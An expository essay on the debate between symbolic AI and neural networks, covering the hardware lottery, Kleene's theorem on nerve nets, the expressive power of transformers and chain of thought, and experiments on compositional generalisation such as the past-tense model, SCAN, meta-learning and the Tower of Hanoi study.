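The graphics chips of 2012 had little to do with the proofs or the rivalry. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Symbolic programs suited the computers of the 1960s, which carried out one instruction at a time. Networks suited them less well because they do many simple things at once. The SRI group did not get a computer for its simulations until 1964. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the components of the day. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the success of deep learning on graphics chips as an example of the hardware lottery favouring networks.

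*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers also influence what hardware exists, and that the dominant approach in a field influences which new tools people build. LISP is an early example in software, since McCarthy designed it to suit symbolic programs. Suitable hardware was also not enough for an approach to succeed, as neural networks stayed marginal even though Bell Labs built special chips for them long before 2012.

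In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods which can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on what people know about a problem. IBM's work on speech recognition is an example. Its director, Fred Jelinek, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. From the 1970s, his researchers replaced rules of grammar with statistics from a huge collection of text, much of it legal documents from an antitrust case.

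But IBM's system was not a neural network. Sutton's two general methods were learning and search, and the Logic Theorist used search. His argument therefore counts against hand-written knowledge more than against symbols. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that learning systems still contain a lot of human knowledge. For example, designers of image-recognition networks build in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. The researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed similarly thought that the winning network of 2012 would never have worked without extraordinary skill in programming the chips.

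### Which explanation fits the record

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it fails to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Researchers leave networks when someone proves a limit and return when someone overcomes it. | Widrow and the SRI group left before the book appeared, and its theorems did not cover the networks they were trying to train. |
| Rivalry | Networks do badly while symbolic AI controls money and teaching, and recover when it weakens. | Widrow left for signal processing, which had little to do with symbolic AI. The revival of 1986 came when interest in symbolic AI was at its peak. |
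| Computers | Each school does well when the available machines suit its methods. | Readers applied the theorems of 1969 to all networks, and the revival of 1986 did not depend on new machines. |

The last entry in the table relies on Papert's claim that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease". "With ease" may be too strong, since NETtalk needed about 12 hours on a VAX, a type of computer that came out in 1977. But most of the other demonstrations were tiny, and people in 1970 lacked a well-known method for training the networks.

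Each explanation fits one period best. Networks declined in the mid-1960s mainly because nobody could train more than one layer, which is a technical reason, though not a theorem. Rivalry best explains why the decline lasted, because money, computers and students went to symbolic AI and people treated a guess about multilayer networks as a result. More money might have led to back-propagation sooner, but nobody can know, and Denicoff doubted that large grants would have made the difference. Computers and data best explain why networks remained marginal after 1986 and then won so clearly in 2012.

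Symbolic AI's long dominance is therefore weak evidence that thinking requires symbols, since it rested partly on a misreading and on who controlled the funding. The later dominance of networks is better evidence, because it began with an open competition on a shared set of pictures. But the task was to label photographs, so the results could not show whether a network can reason or whether it would need symbols to do so.

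## What a network can compute in principle

Mathematics can answer much of the question of whether some logical inferences are beyond every network. A Turing machine can carry out any derivation that follows fixed rules, including everything the Logic Theorist did, so a network that can do whatever a Turing machine can is also able to carry out any such derivation. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing each proved that no mechanical method can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the logic that includes "all" and "some"), whether the formula is valid. This limit applies to symbolic programs as much as to networks, so it gives neither school an advantage.

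### A remark from 1943

McCulloch and Pitts compared their nets with Turing machines in one paragraph at the end of their paper's technical part. They claimed that a net with a tape, scanners to read it and output cells to operate it can compute exactly the numbers a Turing machine can. They added that nets with circles but no tape can compute only some of these numbers. They wrote that all this was "easily shown", but gave no proof.

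Piccinini points out that the paper does not prove that its nets can compute anything a digital computer can, though later writers have often credited it with doing so. He adds that McCulloch and Pitts expected nets without a tape to be weaker than Turing machines. McCulloch himself helped to spread the mistake by telling a colleague in a letter that the paper "shows that such nets can compute any computable number". The paper's paragraph on computability also mistakenly lists "primitive recursiveness" as equivalent to Turing's definition of computability, although the primitive recursive functions are only some of the functions that a Turing machine can compute.

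McCulloch and Pitts thought the comparison gave Turing's definition a "psychological justification", because organisms and Turing machines can compute the same things. This assumes that brains are nets of the kind they described. To compute everything a Turing machine can, an organism also needs something like a tape, such as pencil and paper.

### Nets with circles

The output of a loop-free net depends only on inputs from a fixed number of recent steps, but a loop can preserve a trace of an event indefinitely. McCulloch and Pitts devoted three theorems to loops. Theorem VIII gives a formula for each cell of a net with loops, and Theorem IX is an attempt to characterise everything such nets can do. They admitted that lack of space had made the argument very sketchy, and promised to expand it in a later publication.

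Theorem X is easier to use. It describes a collection of formulas that nets with circles can certainly realise. The collection includes every formula of the loop-free theory, and anyone can build further ones with three phrases:

- "at some step so far"
- "at every step so far"
- "the number of this step leaves remainder m when divided by n"

Each phrase corresponds to a simple loop. For the first, a cell keeps itself firing once the input has fired, as the memory cell for bell and food did after the pairing. For the second, a cell with a threshold of 2 has only two synapses, one from the input and one from itself. It fires only when both are active, so it stops for good as soon as the input misses a step. If it was already firing at the start, it therefore computes "the input has fired at every step so far". For the third, a ring of n cells passes a single pulse around, so each cell fires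 at every nth step.

### Kleene's theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene made the subject rigorous. *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, called the 1943 treatment of loops obscure and described an apparent counterexample. In his net, a cell fires only if the input has fired at every step so far and two other cells both fired at the first step. As he read the 1943 formulas, knowing that one suitably chosen cell fired at the start should have been enough. He wrote that the example "discouraged us from further attempts to decipher Part III", and he worked out his own theory instead.

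Kleene asked what kinds of *event* a net can signal by the firing of one cell. An event is any property of the input's history, such as "the input has fired at least twice". A *definite* event concerns only a fixed number of the latest steps, and nets without loops can signal definite events but no others. Kleene thought such nets were far too limited to explain a human life. In his example, Solomon Grundy, the man in the nursery rhyme, burns his hand on a stove on Monday. If his brain had no loops, one piece of wiring would keep him from touching the stove on Tuesday and a partly different piece would do so on Wednesday. If he lived longer than his chains of delay cells could hold past input, he would forget one day from the beginning of his life for every extra day he lived.

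A *regular* event is one that somebody can build from definite events with three operations:

- E or F happens.
- F happens, and E follows immediately.
- F happens, and E follows any number of times in a row, including none.

Kleene said he would welcome a more descriptive word than "regular", but the name stuck. Programmers still search text with "regular expressions", which use the same operations.

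A *finite automaton* is a machine with a finite number of internal states, whose next state depends only on its present state and its input. Every net is a finite automaton, because each cell either fires or does not, which gives a net of c cells at most 2^c states. Kleene proved that for every regular event, some net detects it two steps later, and that finite automata can detect only regular events. Nets with circles can therefore detect exactly the events that finite automata can.

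The first proof joins small nets. For "F, then E", the output of the net for F triggers the net for E, and for repetition the net for E also triggers itself. The second proof follows an automaton from state to state. A path that returns to a state several times splits into round trips that avoid that state in between, so they involve one state fewer. Repeating the argument removes the states one by one, until only single steps remain, which the three operations combine.

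Both theorems require control over the net's starting state. Kleene imagined robots that abandon ship when they have smelled no rat for three hours and then see land. If they are switched on in harbour with no cells firing, they all jump overboard three steps later, because a net that has just started is in the same state as one that has gone hours without smelling a rat. An extra cell that fires at every step from the start fixes this. A robot then jumps only if that cell was already firing when the three hours began.

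In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott named McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 nerve nets as one of the first versions of the finite automaton, and said that Kleene's work had particularly influenced them. They considered finite automata a better approximation to physical machines than Turing machines are, and doubted that a Turing machine's extra power mattered much in practice.

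### Counting pulses and matching brackets

"The input has fired an odd number of times" is a regular event, and three cells can detect it if the pulses are suitably spaced. The cells form the two-layer net for "exactly one of p and q", with the input as p and the net's output fed back as q. Cell A therefore responds to a pulse that arrives when the output is not firing, and cell B responds to the output when no pulse arrives. In this example, pulses arrive at steps 1, 5 and 7.

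| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | fires | – | – | – | fires | – | fires | – | – |
| Cell A | – | fires | – | – | – | – | – | fires | – |
| Cell B | – | – | – | fires | – | – | – | – | – |
| Output | – | – | fires | – | fires | – | – | – | fires |

At every odd-numbered step, the output shows whether the number of pulses up to two steps earlier was odd. It fires at steps 3 and 5 after one pulse, is silent at step 7 after two, and fires at step 9 after three.

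A signal takes two steps to go round the loop, so the net counts correctly only if pulses arrive at odd-numbered steps. Pulses at steps 1 and 2 would start two separate counts, and the output would fire at every step from then on, although the total is even. Kleene had the same problem whenever a repeated event was shorter than the net's delay. He solved it by regrouping the input into longer stretches, so a larger net can count pulses that arrive at any step.

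Minsky and Papert's perceptrons needed a unit connected to every point of the retina to tell whether the number of active points was odd or even. The loop needs only three cells for an input of any length, because the pulses arrive one after another.

No finite net can check whether brackets match in strings of every length. In "(()())" every bracket has a partner, while in "(()" one does not. A machine that reads such strings from left to right has to keep track of how many brackets are still open. A net of ten cells has at most 1,024 states, but there are 1,025 possible counts from 0 to 1,024 opening brackets, so two different counts must leave it in the same state. Suppose they are 3 and 700. If three closing brackets follow, the net gives the same answer in both cases, although the brackets match only in the first. A bigger net fails in the same way on longer strings. Kleene's own example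 of an event that no finite automaton can report was an input that fires at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and at no others. The gaps between firings grow without limit, but during a long enough gap the automaton's states must begin to repeat, so it cannot keep track of how long the gap has lasted.

Formulas of propositional logic can have brackets nested to any depth, so no fixed net of this kind can distinguish well-formed formulas from ill-formed ones at every length. It is less clear whether this limit matters for a theory of the mind, because the depth a net can handle grows quickly with the number of cells, while people lose track of clauses inside clauses after two or three levels unless they can write something down.

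Kleene noted that a Turing machine can be regarded as a finite automaton that stores information in its surroundings and retrieves it later. He left open whether the comparison would be useful.

### A tape made of digits

In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units and no external tape can simulate any Turing machine, if its units have graded activities of unlimited precision. Each unit computes a weighted sum and cuts it off below 0 and above 1. The weights are ordinary fractions.

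Their networks store the tape in the digits of the units' activities. A network can check whether brackets match using one number, which starts at 1, halves at each opening bracket and doubles at each closing one. For "(()())" it runs through 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The brackets match if the number ends at 1 and no doubling would have taken it above 1. Storing a whole tape requires two numbers, one for the symbols to the left of the machine's head and one for the rest.

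The theorem is correct, but it assumes unlimited precision. At a depth of 1,000 brackets, the unit has to distinguish 1/2^1000 from 1/2^1001. Noise in a neuron would hide such a small difference, and a computer stores each activity in a fixed number of bits. Kleene's second theorem covers any machine with finitely many parts, each with finitely many states, so a recurrent network with 16-bit activities is still a finite automaton. Siegelmann and Sontag also showed that networks whose weights may be any real numbers can compute things that no Turing machine can, which is a good reason to distrust the assumption of such weights. The networks can do this because a single weight with infinitely many digits can contain an endless list of answers.

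### One pass through a transformer

A transformer computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, with no loops. Theorists compare this pass with a *threshold circuit*, a loop-free net of cells for "and", "or", "not" and "majority". A majority cell fires when more than half of its inputs do. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists use a family of circuits, one for every length n. The number of cells may grow as fast as some fixed power of n, but the depth, which is the length of the longest path through the circuit, must stay constant.

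*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved. Its central bound is that one pass through a transformer can recognise only what threshold circuits of constant depth can recognise. The bound assumes a fixed number of layers, the usual *softmax* attention (which gives every position some weight), and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that precision is about 20 bits, enough to store a position or a count. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit, using majority cells to compute averages over many positions. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is too.

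If a transformer's precision stays fixed as the text gets longer, "and", "or" and "not" cells are enough to imitate it. Constant-depth circuits without majority cells cannot tell, for every input length, whether most of their inputs are on, so neither can such a transformer. Both bounds are nearly exact, because transformers whose vectors may grow with the input can do everything the corresponding circuits can. The bounds apply to models in which every position can attend to every other. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that these are more powerful than text-generating models that write no chain of thought.

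Threshold circuits of constant depth can multiply, divide and sort, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). They can also check whether brackets match. For each position, a cell checks that the closing brackets so far do not outnumber the opening ones. Other cells check that the totals are equal, and an "and" cell combines the results. The argument against the ten-cell net does not apply here, because the circuit grows with the input, as does a transformer's store of vectors.

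One pass is short of successive steps, though. Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody reads out a long list of swaps. A net with circles can keep track of the cups however long the list is, since five cups have only 120 possible orders. Most theorists believe that threshold circuits of constant depth cannot do this for lists of every length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* connects such *state tracking* with following characters through a story, analysing chess moves and running code. But the impossibility rests on an unproved conjecture about circuits. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed a much weaker claim as open, namely that some problem which a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time is beyond these circuits. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's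 length.)

### Formulas about earlier positions

Some theorists describe a single pass with logical formulas instead of circuits, and these formulas resemble those McCulloch and Pitts used in 1943. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a result for transformers in which each head attends to exactly one position, never a later one, and which receive no information about position numbers. These transformers recognise exactly what can be defined by formulas using "and", "or", "not", "all", "some" and the relation "earlier than". *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) lists a related result, that transformers with softmax attention to earlier positions can realise at least every formula of a tense logic with counting. This logic can express conditions such as "so far there have been more a's than b's".

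Theorem X builds its formulas in a similar way from "at some step so far" and "at every step so far", with moments in place of positions in a text. Its formulas can count steps but not pulses, so none expresses "an odd number of pulses so far", a property that the transformers with single-position heads cannot recognise either. The three-cell loop can recognise it, which is consistent with Theorem X because the theorem describes only some of what nets with circles can do. The similarity in form does not show that one result came from the other, and Kolaitis and Sengupta do not cite the 1943 paper.

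### Writing as a loop and as a tape

A chain of thought gives a model a new pass for every token. To follow the cups, the model can write down their order after every swap, so each pass has to handle only the latest order and one more swap. The text carries the order from one pass to the next, much as the feedback connection carried the count in the pulse counter.

The text can also serve as a tape, even though the model cannot erase anything. The model writes an entry for each step of the Turing machine, with the machine's internal configuration, the symbol it prints and the direction in which its head moves. To work out which symbol is under the head now, the model:

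1. adds up the moves so far to find the head's present square;
2. finds the most recent step at which the head was on that square;
3. copies the symbol that the machine printed there.

If the moves were right, right and left, the head is one square to the right of its starting point. It was last there after the first move, so the model looks up what the machine printed next.

The power this adds depends on how much the model may write. The table gives results from Kolaitis and Sengupta for inputs of n tokens, all with precision that grows logarithmically. "Hard" attention here means a head averages over only its highest-scoring positions.

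| Length of chain of thought | Attention | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to log n | softmax | no more than threshold circuits of constant depth |
| proportional to n | hard | everything that takes linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| up to a fixed power of n | hard | exactly what a Turing machine can do in polynomial time |
| unlimited | softmax | anything a Turing machine can do |

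The last row is a 2026 result by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues. It matters because practical models use softmax attention, while several earlier proofs relied on hard attention and arbitrary precision.

The polynomial row also implies a limit on logic. The truth table for a propositional formula with k letters has 2^k rows. A chain of polynomial length could settle the validity of every such formula only if P equals NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The same limit applies to a symbolic program that runs in polynomial time.

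A model can also repeat its computation without writing tokens, as a looped transformer does by passing its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. According to 2025 results summarised in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looping can do everything a deterministic chain of thought can do with the same number of repetitions. With a logarithmic number of repetitions, it can do more. One reason is that each repetition revises every position at once, whereas a chain of thought grows one token at a time. To follow 1,024 swaps, a looped model could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds.

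These theorems refute the claim that networks are inherently unable to carry out logical derivations, at least for networks whose memory and number of steps can grow. They leave largely open whether a network needs symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn always accepted that a network could implement a Turing machine, and the transformer that imitates one works by writing symbols and reading them back. A connectionist can answer that only the proofs rely on this method, and that a trained model may use its text quite differently.

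### From possible weights to trained ones

The theorems on what transformers can do show that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them, but not that training would find them. Proofs about training are separate and harder. The theorems also cover inputs of every length, while a real model has a maximum input length, for example 256,000 tokens. A limit that holds for unlimited inputs might never show at that size, and a model with the power to solve a problem at every length might still fail on short examples. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating the theorems to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field. With enough room to write, a transformer can follow any list of swaps, but only if its training has led it to record the order of the cups correctly after each one.

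## Can a network learn a rule and apply it to new cases?

To test whether a network has learned a rule, experimenters train it on some cases and test it on others. The results may bear on any of three claims. The first is that the network correctly handles new combinations of familiar parts, which is called compositional generalisation. The second is that it makes the same mistakes as people, which suggests that it works as they do. The third is that it helps to explain systematicity, as Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. Evidence for one claim often does not support the others. A pocket calculator, for example, adds correctly but does not make human mistakes or help to explain how people add.

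### The past tense of English verbs

Children learning English usually get their first few past tenses right, including irregular ones such as "came" and "went". Later they start to say "comed" or "camed", and they add "-ed" to a verb that an experimenter has just invented. Eventually they go back to the correct irregular forms. Many psychologists concluded that children had discovered a rule and were applying it too widely.

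In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce these stages in a network that contained no such rule. It had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Every input was connected directly to every output, with no hidden units. The network learned by Rosenblatt's procedure, which changes weights only after a mistake.

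Rumelhart and McClelland explained the mechanism with a small network of eight inputs and eight outputs. Each input pattern has one active unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The rule is to keep the first two units and swap 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The only exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. The network first trained on the exception and one regular example, and learned both fairly well. When it then trained on all 18 patterns, it began turning 1-4-7 into 1-4-8, much as a child says "comed", because the other 17 patterns all followed the rule. After 500 rounds it got the exception right too.

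The same weights can produce both the rule and the exception. Suppose output unit 7 fires when its total input is above 0. Its weights are 3 each from input units 1 and 4, −5 from input unit 7, 5 from input unit 8, and 0 from the rest.

| Input | Total at output unit 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1-4-7 (the exception) | 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 | fires, as it should |
| 1-5-7 | 3 − 5 = −2 | silent, as it should be |
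| 2-4-7 | 3 − 5 = −2 | silent, as it should be |
| 2-5-8 | 5 | fires, as it should |

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the full network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. For about 20 rounds after the change, forms such as "comed" were stronger than the correct ones, and then the correct forms recovered.

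Finally, they tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training. It clearly favoured the correct past tense for 48 of the 72 regular verbs. For another 12, the correct form competed with a wrong one. Only wrong forms were strong for six, and no form was strong for the remaining six. For the irregular verbs "weep" and "cling", it produced "wept" and "clung" alongside "weeped" and "clinged". Some errors were odd, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that people were unlikely to say these, but most such responses were weak. They added that young children in a well-known experiment had given invented verbs a regular past tense only 51 per cent of the time.

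Two years later, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince brought eight charges against the model in *On Language and Connectionism*. One was that it could not represent certain words. The network recorded which stretches of three sounds a word contained, but not their order or how often they occurred. If letters stand for sounds and # marks the edge of a word, "banana" and an invented word "bananana" contain the same stretches: #ba, ban, ana, nan and na#. The network could therefore never give them different past tenses. Rumelhart and McClelland knew of no two real words with this problem, but a theory of how people handle words should allow for new words.

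Pinker and Prince also held that the model could learn rules found in no human language, and that it explained the children's stages wrongly. The training schedule makes the second criticism easy to understand. The errors began just when the researchers raised the share of regular verbs in the training set from 20 to 80 per cent. Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that they had exaggerated the change, but pointed out that young children's vocabularies do grow explosively. The simulation shows that a network will overuse "-ed" if its examples change in this way, but it is much weaker evidence that children do so for the same reason.

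The critics Pinker and Prince wrote in a letter that the issue was what people learn and how they learn it, and that they had never claimed networks could not learn the past tense. In another letter, Prince and Pinker (1988) wrote that connectionists "can't have it both ways" and must choose between two kinds of network. Simple networks make interesting predictions and can explain some things but not others, while networks general enough to learn anything explain nothing until someone mentions the rules they happen to implement.

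Researchers tested the predictions with invented verbs. People will accept "splung" as the past tense of "spling", which resembles "cling", but they will not accept "nust" for "nist". They add "-ed" as readily to the strange-sounding "ploamph" as to the ordinary-sounding "plip". This fits a rule that applies to any stem, whereas the 1986 network's regular endings depended heavily on how closely a new verb resembled familiar ones. However, McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002) argued that people's regular past tenses also depend on a verb's sound and meaning, and that children acquire them gradually, neither of which would be expected from a rule that considers only whether a word is a verb.

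Later networks fixed many of the first one's faults. A symbolic learning program did much better than some early networks on unseen verbs, but a better network then beat the program. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a network that reads and writes a word one sound at a time, and concluded that it avoided most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. But Corkery and colleagues (2019), in *Are We There Yet?*, found that its answers for invented verbs changed from one training run to another, and that an older rule-based model matched people's answers better. Networks had become good at forming the past tense, but it was not clear that they were good models of how people do it. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear which side had won the debate, although the first network had encouraged an interest in the statistics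 of language that spread widely.

The past tense is a weak test of systematicity because adding "-ed" to a stem is a single operation, while the sentences about Ann and Bill require combining several parts.

### Jumping twice

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a test of whether a network can apply a learned rule to new cases. The network has to translate commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In the best-known version, the training commands use other verbs in many combinations but include "jump" only by itself. The network then has to translate commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice".

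Lake and Baroni's networks got nearly all new commands right when the test was a random sample, but only about 1 per cent right when the commands combined "jump" with other words. People find such combinations trivial. Every training example with "jump" had the same one-word answer, so nothing in training led the network to treat "jump" as one verb among others. The failure resembles Marcus's example of the network that learned to copy only even numbers.

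Five years later a standard transformer did no better. It made no errors on the random sample but failed on more than 99 per cent of the "jump" commands. Like Li and Webb's shortcut networks, it was accurate on familiar kinds of cases without having learned the rule.

### Practice in learning languages

Lake and Baroni then changed the training instead of the network. For *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they invented small languages whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. In one, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" makes the colour before it appear three times, "blicket" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it.

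| Instruction | Correct output |
|---|---|
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green |

A fourth colour word, "zup", appeared only by itself among the 14 examples, as "jump" had in SCAN. Twenty-five people studied the examples and then translated ten new instructions, some of which combined "zup" with the operations. The examples stayed on the screen, so they hardly had to rely on memory.

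The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 such languages, each with its own randomly chosen meanings and operations. For every question, it received the examples and the new instruction together as one input. Training adjusted the weights across all the languages, but the weights stayed fixed during the test, so the network had to work out a new language from the examples in its input. Lake and Baroni call this training method meta-learning for compositionality.

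| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Right when the output was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that translated each word as one colour | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's figures come from sampling its answers according to their probabilities. When the best of ten networks instead always gave its most probable answer, it got everything right.

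The network's correct answers are more impressive than its human-like errors, because Lake and Baroni trained it to make those errors. During training, they sometimes replaced the correct answer with a typical human mistake, at about the rate they had seen in people. A symbolic model with the same biases predicted people's answers to this task as well as the network did. The network had a clear advantage only in a second experiment, where 29 other people guessed the meanings of instructions without any examples. For that experiment, it trained on some participants' guesses and had to predict those of others.

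A similar training method reduced the error rate on SCAN's "jump" commands to 0.22 per cent. The network still failed on every command that needed a longer output than those in training. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their method works only when a new language is of the same general kind as the practice languages.

They nevertheless said they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They suggested that systematicity may come from incentive and practice, and that children, who get better at learning words as they grow, may acquire it that way. This proposal offers a mechanism that could explain why minds are systematic, which correct behaviour alone would not do. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) reject the claim of success in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They agree that a training method that *reliably* produced such abilities would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's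 main point, but they dispute that this one does.

### How far the practice carries

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the most systematic network Lake and Baroni had released. They kept the original operations and types of example, but changed the instruction the network had to translate. They generated 100 random instructions and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours and operations. The network solved 51 of them under every assignment, 24 under some, and 25 under none.

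One of the failures has the form "wif blicket zup kiki zup fep". The correct output is zup's colour three times, then wif's, zup's and wif's. Lake and Baroni had reported success on the same instruction with "zup" in place of "wif". On the new version, the network was right for 1,993 of 4,320 assignments, or 46 per cent. Another 1,045 answers would be right if "blicket" applied to everything after it, which was not the intended reading in the original language. Counting those as correct still leaves 30 per cent wrong.

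Accuracy on this instruction also depended on which colour "zup" stood for. It was 62 per cent for green and 16 per cent for yellow, although nothing in the task distinguishes one colour from another. When Goodale and Mascarenhas wrote to Lake, he suggested shuffling the examples in case their order was causing the trouble. Shuffling raised overall accuracy from 46 to 64 per cent, but accuracy was still lowest for yellow.

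The network could learn a word that meant repeating a colour two to eight times, though less reliably as the number grew. It failed on "repeat nine times", but also on "repeat once", so length alone cannot be the reason. In all the practice languages, operations produced between two and eight colours. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any operations that produced four colours. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though they had practised with three and five.

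To see why the network did so well in Lake and Baroni's own tests, Woydt and colleagues looked at the 200 languages set aside to check it during training. If one ignores which word names which operation, 179 of them contain a combination of operations that already occurred in the practice languages. For most of them, therefore, the network had to attach new words to a familiar set of operations. On the three languages where it did worst, it answered only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of questions correctly.

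Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, separated these possibilities with better controls. They retrained the transformer and got 95 per cent accuracy on the usual kind of question. Accuracy stayed at 95 per cent on operations that combined a familiar form of instruction and a familiar output pattern that the network had never practised together. But it fell sharply when they changed one feature that all the practice languages shared, such as the position of the operation's name, even though the network saw just as many examples of the operation.

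Lake and Baroni's stated limits cover that result, since the changed operations lie outside the practised kind. They do not cover the next one. Willkomm and colleagues used two ordinary operations, one that reverses its two parts and one that keeps them in order, and asked for chains of three operations:

1. When they asked for the inner part of a chain by itself, the network translated it correctly.
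2. When they filled in the answer to the inner part and asked only for the last step, the network usually got that right too. For the chain reverse, keep, reverse, it answered both questions correctly in 98.8 per cent of cases.
3. When they asked for the whole of that chain at once, it was never right. Most of its answers would have been correct if all three operations had been reversals.

The chain was no longer than those in training, and the examples showed both operations. A person who gave these answers would seem to know each step but be unable to do two in a row.

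Nobody has tested people on these questions, however. People made mistakes in about a fifth of their answers in the 2023 experiment, so they may also fail in some of the ways the network does. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argued in 2025 that people are imperfect at following rules too and that the gap between people and networks is smaller than ever. Their argument is a fair reason to test people on the chains, but it is less convincing as a defence of a network that does worse when a word means yellow.

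Goodale and Mascarenhas would not be satisfied even by a perfect score, because Lake and Baroni have not shown that practice guarantees systematic behaviour. So far, practice rather often leads to fragments of a language. Willkomm and colleagues add that including the failed chain in the training would give the network one more practised pattern, which is different from being able to work the chain out. An experiment can show whether practice with many chains would carry over to unpractised ones.

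### School problems with new numbers

Large language models come closer to that experiment than any network trained on coloured circles, because their training covers an enormous range of text. They do produce new combinations. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67 per cent of the sentences written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, have a grammatical structure that appears nowhere in its training data. But so much training text may also include the test, or something very like it.

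In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from a standard set of school arithmetic problems into templates, then generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Someone who understands a problem about 12 apples can also solve it with 17. Most of the models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names.

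Another version added a remark that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

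The result with the kiwis supports that conclusion better than the result with the new numbers. The strongest models of 2024 lost very little accuracy when only names and numbers changed, which they could not have done if they had memorised the answers. The study also did not test people, and schoolchildren are easily misled by an irrelevant number that looks relevant.

A model can also fail an altered problem for a reason unrelated to rules. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and the model must say what she believes is inside. GPT-3.5 could solve the original, but often failed when the text said that the bag was transparent. Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. In those cases, the models could apparently keep track of a belief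 but had not inferred that she could see the popcorn.

### A tower of discs

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models trained to write a long chain of thought four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

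The models solved small puzzles and did better on medium ones than models without a chain of thought. Beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero, and near that point they began to write shorter chains of thought even though they had room for longer ones. Giving them the method for solving the tower hardly helped. This last finding seemed the most damaging, since symbolic programs are best at following a given method.

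Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One of the other puzzles asks the player to ferry pairs of people across a river, and it has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The Apple researchers had counted every answer to these unsolvable versions as a failure. Lawsen also pointed out that the largest towers need more moves than the models had room to write. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, or over 300,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, while the limit was about 64,000. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote a correct one.

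The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for those versions of it. The objection about length explains only part of the tower results, because the models were already failing at around eight to ten discs. A ten-disc solution takes 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, which fits easily within the models' output limit.

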